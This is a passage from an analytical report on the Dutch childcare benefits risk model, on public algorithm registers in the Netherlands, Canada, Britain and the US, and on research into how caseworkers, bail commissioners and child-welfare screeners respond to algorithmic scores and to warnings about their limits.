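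The tax authority gave misleading answers to outsiders who asked about nationality. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 Toeslagen's director conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. Toeslagen also assured the National Ombudsman that a "second nationality" was not a reason for selection. This was literally true, since the model considered only whether someone was Dutch, but a reader could easily have concluded that nationality played no role. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had put his investigators on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

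### How much of the harm came from the model

In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits department, now called Dienst Toeslagen, tried to establish what happened to people whose claims the model had selected for manual review. The model had selected nearly 93,000 claims from about 80,000 people, and reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. About 5,500 of the 80,000 were also recognised victims of the scandal. By June 2021 the government had already paid at least €30,000 each to 19,000 parents, so even by that early count, the model had not selected most of the victims.

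The department then compared 1,200 claims the model had selected with 1,200 that had come up for review in other ways. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare, the other claims were reviewed only because the amounts were high, and reviewers treated the two groups much alike. They phoned parents or others involved in 96 of the 600 cases from the model and 77 of the others. Not counting a group chosen because they were victims, the state had recognised 146 of 500 applicants in the model's group as victims and 145 of 500 in the other.

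The study is good evidence that the model did not make reviews harsher. But this is a low standard, because reviews of both kinds could ruin people. Among parents who had not replied fully to a first letter, reviewers sent reminders to about a third of those the model had selected and to 7 per cent of the others. They also marked people from the model's group more often for a manual check of every future change, 233 times in 600 against 186. Two outside professors checked the study's design and results, but the department's own staff examined the files. They did not judge whether the decisions were right.

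The study also leaves out the harm of being selected for review. Staffing determined the number of reviews, so without the model, officials would probably have reviewed just as many parents, but different ones. The model therefore mainly concentrated a harsh procedure on low-income single parents, many of them recent immigrants. It may also have increased the total harm, if it was better than other methods at finding claims with small mistakes. Nobody can now reconstruct who would have been selected without it.

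The model and the fraud investigations were also less separate than the government first claimed. In December 2021 Van Huffelen wrote that the CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later her successor, State Secretary De Vries (2022), corrected this. A screening team that helped start CAF investigations at Toeslagen had added the risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on to fraud teams. Toeslagen had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in a terrorist financing case.

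A score that estimated the chance of a mistake had thus become a sign of possible fraud. A written statement of the model's purpose and unsuitable uses, as on a model card, might have warned the fraud teams. The effect on parents is uncertain. The consultancy PwC studied this wider use in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) and found that sharing scores in the joint projects had not directly led to benefit cuts.

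### The warnings of 2017

Warnings about the wider practice were much clearer. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the national audit office, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. These warnings were too general for a reviewer to use in deciding a particular claim.

Sandra Palmen was the coordinator responsible for legal and professional standards at Toeslagen. In December 2016 her manager asked her to look into the handling of CAF 11. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the tax authority had broken the law when it stopped parents' benefits. Within days Palmen wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted reprehensibly and advising it to change course completely and compensate the parents.

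Toeslagen's management discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group on compensation. Palmen could not attend the group's first meeting two days later, and it is unclear whether the group ever discussed her memo. Management did not take the memo to the tax authority's director-general, apparently because it wanted to wait for an investigation by the National Ombudsman.

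The Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families, and that parents could not find out which evidence was missing. Within five months, a court, the department's own legal expert and an independent watchdog had all given it the same basic message. It still did not compensate the parents, and the strict reviews continued for another two years.

In June 2019 auditors searched about three million computer files for documents on CAF 11. They checked only file and folder names and did not find the memo. The chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, recalled that it came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry the following year. After the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked for the memo, the government sent parliament a copy on 19 October 2020 but removed Palmen's personal views on policy, which was standard practice according to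 the covering letter, *Verzoek documenten bij AO 15 oktober 2020*. When the finance ministry commissioned PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), it gave November 2020 as the month parliament received the memo, perhaps because the earlier copy was incomplete.

De Vries (2022) later agreed with MPs that stronger action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery. That is probably right for parents whose benefits Toeslagen stopped after that date. Stronger action would not have fixed the model, which the memo was not about, but milder reviews would have made selection by the model much less dangerous.

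### Inquiries, the fine and compensation

The first parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned a month later, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts. The government later promised a compulsory register of public algorithms.

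*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the February 2024 report of a second inquiry, examined the model more closely. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the inquiry found that the model was technically inadequate, lacked statistically relevant indicators and had no correction for bias. It also found that officials had confused the risk of errors with the risk of fraud, and that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Van Huffelen had written that staff used only indicators with predictive value. Both claims may be right, because an indicator can predict a strict reviewer's decision without predicting whether the claim for benefits is wrong.

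In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister for unlawfully using nationality, more than two years after the model's last monthly run.

Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive €30,000, or more if their losses were greater. This compensates them for harm from a review that followed selection by the model, but not for the selection itself. Amnesty had called for separate compensation for people the model selected partly because they were not Dutch. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether to pay people for having been selected, and no later decision appears to be on record. A state commission on discrimination noted in *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) that redress for profiling can cost billions and that officials still often treat the use of profiles as a technical choice.

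Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025 Dienst Toeslagen staff warned in an internal memo that victims were not getting all the relevant documents from their files. De Kruif reported in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that Palmen's ministry had confirmed the memo never reached her.

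## What public algorithm registers record

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. The Dutch government launched one in 2022, partly at parliament's request. The government's benefits department still uses an algorithm that isn't on the list, as Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December, citing the newspaper de Volkskrant. The algorithm, Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), looks for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can help them report changes in salary or housing in time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help, most of whom the department had found with the algorithm.

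The Netherlands Court of Audit had reported serious defects in May 2025. It was concerned that the department might use what parents said for supervision or fraud detection, because colleagues who investigate abuse could open the advisers' notes. An adviser who knew this could warn parents before they talked about their finances. The Court had published its concern, but the register did not mention it.

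An official who acts on an algorithm's output can learn about a limitation from a register only if the agency lists the algorithm and describes the limitation there, and the official reads the entry.

### What the Dutch register lists

On 5 June 2026 the register contained 1,450 descriptions and 513 organisations had joined it, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). It had 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. Agencies had classed 41 of the algorithms as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" and 757 as "other". Just over half of the entries therefore describe algorithms that the agencies presumably considered less important.

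An organisation can join a register without publishing anything. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Zwolle, Maastricht and Zoetermeer had joined but published none. Cities of that size probably use some algorithms.

Nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use, so these totals can't show how complete the register is. The most useful baseline is the Court of Audit's 2024 report on AI in the national government, which senators raised with the government in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025). National bodies had reported 433 AI systems to the Court, and only 5 per cent of these, about 22, were in the register.

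Open State (2024), which campaigns for open government, gave an even lower estimate, that agencies had published 2 per cent of all impactful algorithms in the register's first two years. If all the entries then were for impactful algorithms, this implies a total of nearly 34,000. If the proportion of entries for impactful algorithms was the same as in 2026, the total would be about 15,000. Both totals depend on broad assumptions about what counts as an impactful algorithm, so the 2 per cent is much less reliable than the Court's figure, which is based on systems that agencies had reported.

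Coverage has probably risen since 2024. Ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and the number of entries in the register has more than doubled. But this growth can't be used to update the 5 per cent figure, because the register also covers municipalities and simple algorithms that aren't AI.

In September 2025, no Dutch law required agencies to register their algorithms, though the EU's AI Act has its own registration duties. State Secretary Van Marum told parliament that month, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), that he did not yet consider a legal obligation appropriate. He expected more from the Algoritmekader, a government guide to the rules for algorithms, which he wanted to develop into a standard that auditors could use to check agencies.

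A year later the government's internal audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, asked eight national organisations about this guide. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), six had been largely unfamiliar with it, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Van Marum's alternative to a legal duty was therefore hardly in use. That weakens his case for waiting, although he had presented the guide as unfinished.

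### Where a limitation would go

The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) prescribes the contents of an entry in its publication standard. In a consultation version, the fields on responsible use include purpose and impact, considerations, human intervention, risk management and impact assessments. Others cover the data, the technical method and the supplier. None of these is specifically for limitations. The city with the hypothetical home-care tool could write under "considerations" that nobody had tested it on people under 65, and under "human intervention" that a nurse visits every younger applicant. It could also fill in every field without mentioning either fact.

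The audit service checked 37 entries from ten national organisations. Gemeente.nu reports that agencies almost always completed the administrative fields properly, but the substantive fields usually did not follow the standard. Under "considerations", agencies listed almost only advantages. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of the entries. A third of the entries made no sense to an outsider.

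The one-sided considerations resemble the answers in American vendors' FactSheets. A public agency has already decided to use the algorithm and may not want to publish arguments against its own decision, even though it isn't selling anything.

An empty field for impact assessments may mean that no one did an assessment or that no one recorded it. The audit service's study of the guide suggests that the work often wasn't done. Only three of the eight organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. An agency that doesn't measure whether its algorithm achieves its purpose will have little to record about the algorithm's failures.

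The sample is small and covers only national bodies, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for the whole register. Ministries had supplied only 4 per cent of the entries by the end of 2024, according to Open State. Large cities with experienced staff may do better than the sampled bodies, and small towns that rely on suppliers may do worse.

The quality of the forms seems to have improved. In a student thesis on the early register, Janssen found that agencies had correctly completed on average only 15 per cent of the fields that require a particular type of data. Since December 2023, the web form has shown editors an error message when they leave certain fields incomplete. Software can check that a date field contains a date, but it cannot detect whether an agency has left out the main drawback of its algorithm. When the Algoritmeregister team asked users what they most wanted improved, the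 top request was for fewer empty and badly completed fields.

### Descriptions written by suppliers

Municipalities buy many of their algorithms, often the same ones as their neighbours. To save them work, the Algorithm Register began offering templates in February 2024. An official using the web form can choose a supplier's description of its product, adapt it and publish it as the municipality's own entry. Its *Release notes* (2024) mention nine initial templates, from companies that mainly serve municipalities. Others followed that spring for software that anonymises documents, and Amsterdam contributed one for its system for handling residents' reports about public spaces.

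Templates are a sensible way to describe a product's technical method, because the supplier knows it better than municipal staff do. If the supplier of an anonymisation tool wrote that it often misses handwritten names, every municipality that used the template would publish that warning. But the supplier might leave the warning out, and then it would be missing from all of their entries. Readers who found the same description in 20 entries could easily think that 20 municipalities had examined the product, even though the supplier wrote the description.

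A supplier also can't know how each municipality uses its product. One town may have a clerk read every anonymised page before publication, while another checks one document in 50. The field on human intervention should differ between them even though the software is the same, so an official who publishes the template unchanged may describe a check that nobody performs. No published study appears to have compared the templates with the entries based on them, which would be a simple way to find out how much municipalities add.

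National bodies have a more basic problem with purchased algorithms. According to Gemeente.nu, five of the ten organisations in the audit had no process for registering them, and two of the ten called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, so each may assume that the other will do it. The auditors advised the interior ministry to issue clear guidelines on this.

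### Who uses the register, and what it changes inside agencies

For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents to find out what the Dutch registers achieve. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that publish entries, and the others for oversight authorities and campaign groups, which she regards as the registers' key users. She found that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither the oversight authorities nor the campaign groups currently find the registers useful.

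A later investigation by the campaign group Bits of Freedom (2025) studied how the ten largest Dutch municipalities comply with data protection law when they use algorithms. The group consulted the national register, but requested the impact assessments under freedom of information law. Eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for deciding on these requests. Links to the assessments in the register would have saved both sides this work.

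Nieuwenhuizen is more positive about the effect of registers inside organisations. To write an entry, somebody has to find out which algorithms the organisation has, what they are for and who is responsible for them. She thinks this may push agencies to use algorithms more responsibly, and concludes that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

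In an interview with NL Digital Government, a staff member at the Dutch market regulator, the ACM, said that the national register had prompted the ACM to update and expand its internal register and to ask whether its algorithms were "up to standard". The account is plausible, but it appeared on a government website that promotes the register, and the ACM, as a regulator, has more reason than most to keep good records.

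The disciplining effect could help a warning get through the earlier stages. An employee who reaches the field for impact assessments may find that none exists and arrange one. But she can also leave the field empty and publish the entry, as agencies apparently did in two thirds of the cases the auditors checked. The effect also requires an agency to start an entry, and the probation service had not registered OxRec when the inspectors examined it. If the service had, an employee might have looked up the validation study to complete the entry, though she would hardly have found the swapped formulas that way.

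The audit found that one organisation assigned responsibilities for each algorithm separately, not just for the organisation as a whole. This takes more work, but it makes a named person answerable for the empty fields.

### Canada's 409 systems

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. The fields in each entry include the system's description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, developer and results. The paper lists no field for limitations or risks, though an agency can mention a weakness in the general description.

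About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, not the public. Many of these are office tools that search, translate or summarise. Others affect decisions about people. The border agency uses a name-matching program, SSAName3, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The program draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review the flags. A reader can't tell whether an officer must stop a flagged traveller or may ignore the flag if the name is common.

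They also found three patterns in how agencies write about uncertainty. Some agencies call their system a pilot or an experiment, which at least signals caution. Others stress accuracy and reliability even though the task is error-prone. For instance, the entry for a tool that verifies identity documents includes the qualification "when certain criteria are met" but does not explain the difficulties that poor images or new kinds of fraud can cause. A third group does not mention uncertainty. Agencies also rarely describe how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

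The employment department uses machine learning on employment insurance claims to identify "cases where a recalculation will not result in any change", according to its register entry. If the system is wrong about a claim and nobody recalculates it, the claimant may lose money without knowing. A field for limitations could record how often this happens and for which kinds of claim, which the officer handling the claim and the claimant would both want to know.

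The 86 per cent comes from a field in the register, so it is a reliable description of the entries. The findings on uncertainty and training depend more on interpretation. One member of the team did the initial coding and the others discussed it, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed. Das and colleagues also argue that the omissions leave front-line staff to work out for themselves how a system fails, which goes further than their evidence because they studied only the register. A border officer, for example, may have had training and a manual that the entry doesn't mention.

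Independent evidence indicates that some of the underlying documents are missing or unpublished. Canada requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment for automated decision systems. Das and colleagues cite a study in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, so the figure isn't a compliance rate, but exemptions alone are unlikely to explain it.

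The register also omits some systems altogether. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, is not listed under that name, although critics have raised concerns about it for years. The department may have described it under another name or decided that it isn't AI.

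### The British and American registers

The United Kingdom and the United States ask more direct questions. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has fields for the risks an agency has identified, what it has done about them, human review of the output, and the training staff need. Central government departments have had to use the standard since February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

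American federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, the 2024 edition included questions about key risks, impact assessments and testing under real conditions. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses that December, so coverage was much broader than in Britain, although the defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Both counts are old, so the current totals are probably higher.

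| Register | Where an agency could record a limitation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Considerations, human intervention, risk management, impact assessments | 1,450 descriptions (June 2026) |
| Canada | No dedicated field; the general description | 409 systems from 42 organisations |
| United Kingdom | Risks and mitigations, human review, staff training | 33 records (January 2025) |
| United States | Key risks, impact assessments and testing, for uses affecting rights or safety | Over 1,700 uses (December 2024) |

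A good question doesn't guarantee a good answer, as the vendors' FactSheets showed, but it does make an omission easier to spot. If a British agency leaves the field for risks blank, a journalist can ask why. The Canadian form has no such field, so an agency can complete it without mentioning risks.

### Whether it matters that officials don't read them

No published study appears to have asked caseworkers, police officers or judges whether they consult a register. Nieuwenhuizen's key users were watchdogs and oversight authorities. The closest is *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper about Avola, a program that Rotterdam caseworkers use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. It applies the written law as a set of rules, and caseworkers can overrule it when a strict reading would not suit someone's circumstances. The paper describes planned workshops in which municipal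 staff and civil society groups would try to reconstruct how the system works from its register entry, but it reports no results.

Governments can reply that they never intended the registers for officials. Van Marum described the Dutch register as primarily a way to be transparent to citizens, though he thought it was becoming more useful to public bodies, regulators and researchers. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the justice ministry helps its organisations write entries in simple Dutch so that citizens can understand them. Caseworkers also shouldn't have to search a public website to learn that a score is unreliable, and need the warning on their screens, next to the score.

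This is a good defence against the complaint that officials don't read registers, but it does little to defend the entries themselves, because citizens need to know about limitations at least as much as officials do. The Algorithm Register's stated aim is to make the application and impact of algorithms understandable. Someone who wants to challenge a decision gets little help from a list of the algorithm's advantages, or from an entry that outsiders can't follow. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform, and *The map is not the territory* summarises the criticism that it is both too technical and not technical enough.

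Canada's government presented its register partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work. Several have already adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A department that borrows a tool needs to know what problems the first department had with it. Without that information in the register, it has to ask the first department or discover the problems itself.

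*The map is not the territory* proposes that registers serve as gateways rather than try to be complete, with a short description that directs each reader to the right documents. This would suit both audiences, since a citizen could stop at the summary while a lawyer or a team manager could open the validation study. But it depends on the link to the impact assessment, the field that Dutch agencies most conspicuously neglect. Without that link, readers have to file a freedom of information request, as Bits of Freedom did.

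An official who never reads the register can still learn of a limitation from someone who does. Suppose the 34-year-old with multiple sclerosis is refused home care after a low risk score. Her lawyer looks up the tool, reads that nobody has tested it on people under 65, and puts this in her objection. The official who reviews the case then has to respond to it. This works only if the city has told her that it used the tool and has included the limitation in the register entry. It would also help only people who object, and the caseworker would go on using the tool's scores for other applicants unless somebody passed the warning back to her.

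## Whether officials decide differently when they know the limits

Even if the caseworker sees the note beside the low risk score, warning that nobody has tested the home-care tool on people as young as 34, she could still follow the score. Few researchers have given officials such a warning and recorded what they decided. Most experiments with warnings used students or members of the public, and most studies of officials at work examined how they used scores without warnings.

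### Deferring to a score, or using it when it suits

Automation bias can lead an official to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or to act on a flag despite contrary evidence. The caseworker would show this bias if she read a neurologist's letter about the applicant's frequent falls but still refused the nurse's visit because the score was low.

Selective adherence means that officials follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. It is hard to notice because an official who often overrules the algorithm looks independent.

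Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for both tendencies. Participants judged teachers using performance predictions that came from either an algorithm or a human expert and conflicted with other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the larger of these, people more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference to this effect.

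The final experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the participants unusually alert to discrimination. The comparison with an expert also means that someone who accepts bad advice from both machines and experts does not count as biased towards automation, even though they still get the case wrong.

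In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock-up of predictive policing software. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, already knew some of the limitations of their risk-scoring tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of the workers' discussions. The workers noticed very high and very low scores but ignored middling ones. When a score differed from their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's history and particular risk factors and lacked context. They were unlikely to change their decision to fit the score.

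The officials knew the limits and used their own judgment, as a warning is meant to make them do, but they cited the limits to justify disagreeing with the tool. A tool that overweights a family's history does so even when the worker agrees with its score, so a worker who takes this weakness seriously should also doubt some of the scores she agrees with.

The officials Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* said they generally combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment and rarely deferred to it. Interviews probably miss some deference, though, because people may not notice it in themselves.

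### General warnings and specific ones

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle advice from AI systems that can be wrong. General warnings that the system might make mistakes are the easiest for organisations to add, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no notice.

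More specific information looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who were told when an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and judging when to rely on it, in all three kinds of task tested. Citing sources also reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made the answers easier to check. Explanations were riskier because they could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

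None of the 18 studies took place in a public agency, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence for specific warnings as limited. Caseworkers have more training than most participants, but they also have more cases to get through and less reason to treat each one as a test.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate.

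Researchers do not yet know how people adjust their trust over repeated, open-ended conversations with a chatbot, according to the same 2026 paper. An overall accuracy figure also has an inherent weakness, because it raises or lowers people's reliance on all answers alike, including the correct ones.

Attaching a confidence level to each answer could avoid this, but the results are mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants could change their answers after receiving high- or low-confidence advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The public switched more often than the cadets under every condition. In the public group used for this comparison, switching did not differ significantly with the adviser's confidence or with whether the adviser was human. In a broader public sample, high confidence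 made people more likely to switch. The cadets' training may explain why they switched less, but the study did not test this.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to public casework. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. Thirty-one worked unaided, and 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent, and the caseworkers had to judge for themselves how accurate it was.

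The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying, although there were only four such questions. Without the chatbot, three quarters of caseworkers' answers were right, which suggests that many caseworkers gave up a correct answer when the chatbot contradicted it.

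Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

A general warning that the chatbot was wrong more than a quarter of the time might have lowered caseworkers' scores by leading them to reject good answers along with bad ones. Unaided caseworkers got 49 per cent of all the questions right, so always following a chatbot with 73 per cent accuracy would have produced a much higher score than ignoring it. Even caseworkers with the worst chatbots scored eight percentage points higher than those without one.

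Caseworkers would have benefited more from knowing which answers to check. In California, for example, an elderly client can deduct travel costs for medical appointments, but a younger client without a disability cannot. If a developer found that its chatbot often confused the two, a note on questions about medical costs would direct caseworkers to the risky answers without reducing their trust in the others. Gosciak and colleagues did not test such notes. They suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible.

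The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment measured how well they could spot errors from memory. Officials who can consult a case file and a rulebook may do better.

### A bail score in Dane County

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how much a score influences officials who have such a file. It used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), not COMPAS. The PSA estimates the risk that a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, based on their age, current charge and criminal history. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which allows release without a payment.

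From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of first hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that they had other information in every case, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes also told them about the defendant's job and family.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from about 1,900 bail hearings. When the PSA was available, decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases. When it wasn't, they matched what it would have recommended in 69.9 per cent. The first figure alone would therefore greatly overstate the tool's influence. Seeing the recommendation did not make the decisions more accurate. The Dutch probation officers' frequent agreement with OxRec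 may likewise overstate that tool's influence.

The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), were similar, with modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when commissioners saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when they did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Across all cases, new criminal activity was almost the same with the PSA (28 per cent) as without it (27 per cent).

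Danser and colleagues thought the most likely reasons were that the PSA was poor at distinguishing risky people from others in Dane County and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimated that only about 5 per cent of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If they are right about the PSA, commissioners demanded money from some people because of scores that were poor measures of their risk. The commissioners could not have known this, since the evidence came from the trial itself, so the trial tested how they responded to a score but not how they would respond to a warning about it.

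The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the results in January 2024. Its *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow. A second trial could show half of the commissioners the finding that the PSA predicts poorly and measure whether they give its scores less weight.

The first trial may also have understated the PSA's influence, because the Dane County commissioners saw its recommendations in only half of their cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers the possibility that judges respond more to an algorithm the more often they see its recommendations.

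In another large field experiment, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*) randomly varied which of two scores admissions officers at a selective US university saw for each of 19,545 applications. The two models that produced the scores had similar overall accuracy but placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score only to direct their attention, with no cut-off. Under those conditions, an arbitrary error in a score does little damage, even if nobody has warned the officers about it.

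### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate, often overrode scores that were wrong because of a software fault. Since August 2016, a tool has scored each report from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the score for the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

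After the tool went into use, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. If a family had been through two earlier investigations, the tool might have counted none and shown a score of 12 instead of 18, without the mandatory label. In most cases the score was right or nearly right.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. Later decisions suggest that they were right. Among the investigated families in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15 per cent of the others.

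Screeners were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory and still 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, there was no such clear sign that they corrected for overestimated risk.

Nobody had warned the screeners about the fault, but they had other information about the family. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the administrative records that the tool was supposed to use. Those records correctly listed the earlier investigations even when the tool had counted none. The screeners had also made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. A screener could therefore reach the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong.

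The tool showed only the score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that listing those facts could have revealed the fault. Such a list could equally have persuaded screeners that they had already seen the records and did not need to open them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues provide the best field evidence that officials can correct an algorithm, but they mostly judged the screeners against the score the tool should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. They also could not test which of the screeners' advantages mattered. It is unknown whether screeners hired after 2016, who have never worked without the score, would do as well.

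### Time and authority to disagree

Officials can use independent information only if they have time to look at it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so they apparently did not spend extra time checking its suggestions. More than a third also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. None of these studies tested whether officials caught more errors when given more time, so the case for giving them more time is plausible but indirect.

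The evidence on officials' authority to overrule an algorithm is stronger, and more mixed. Officials who are free to disagree with an algorithm can correct its errors, but they can also act on their own prejudices. Allegheny County's screeners could reject even a mandatory label if a supervisor agreed, and about a third of the reports with that label were not investigated. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the screeners' judgment also reduced the gap in investigation rates between black and white children to 9 per cent, from the 20 per cent that the algorithm alone would have produced. By contrast, Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which Lee and colleagues also cite, found that judges were more likely to replace the recommended default with harsher conditions for black defendants than for otherwise comparable white defendants.

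Officials also have to consider who will blame them. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied 86 caseworkers at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For a random half of 3,183 job seekers, the caseworkers saw a prediction of how long the person would be unemployed. The predictions were meant to direct more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers instead held more meetings with people predicted to find work quickly.

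Arni and Körtner explain this as a way to avoid blame. If someone with a good prediction stays unemployed, a supervisor may suspect that the caseworker did too little. The model's average error was between 58 and 93 days, depending on the group of job seekers, so its predictions were a weak basis for such a judgment. A caseworker could know this and still feel safer meeting the prediction. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see. The explanation suggests that supervisors should get a warning too, so that they don't treat an uncertain prediction as a target.

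### Amsterdam's Smart Check

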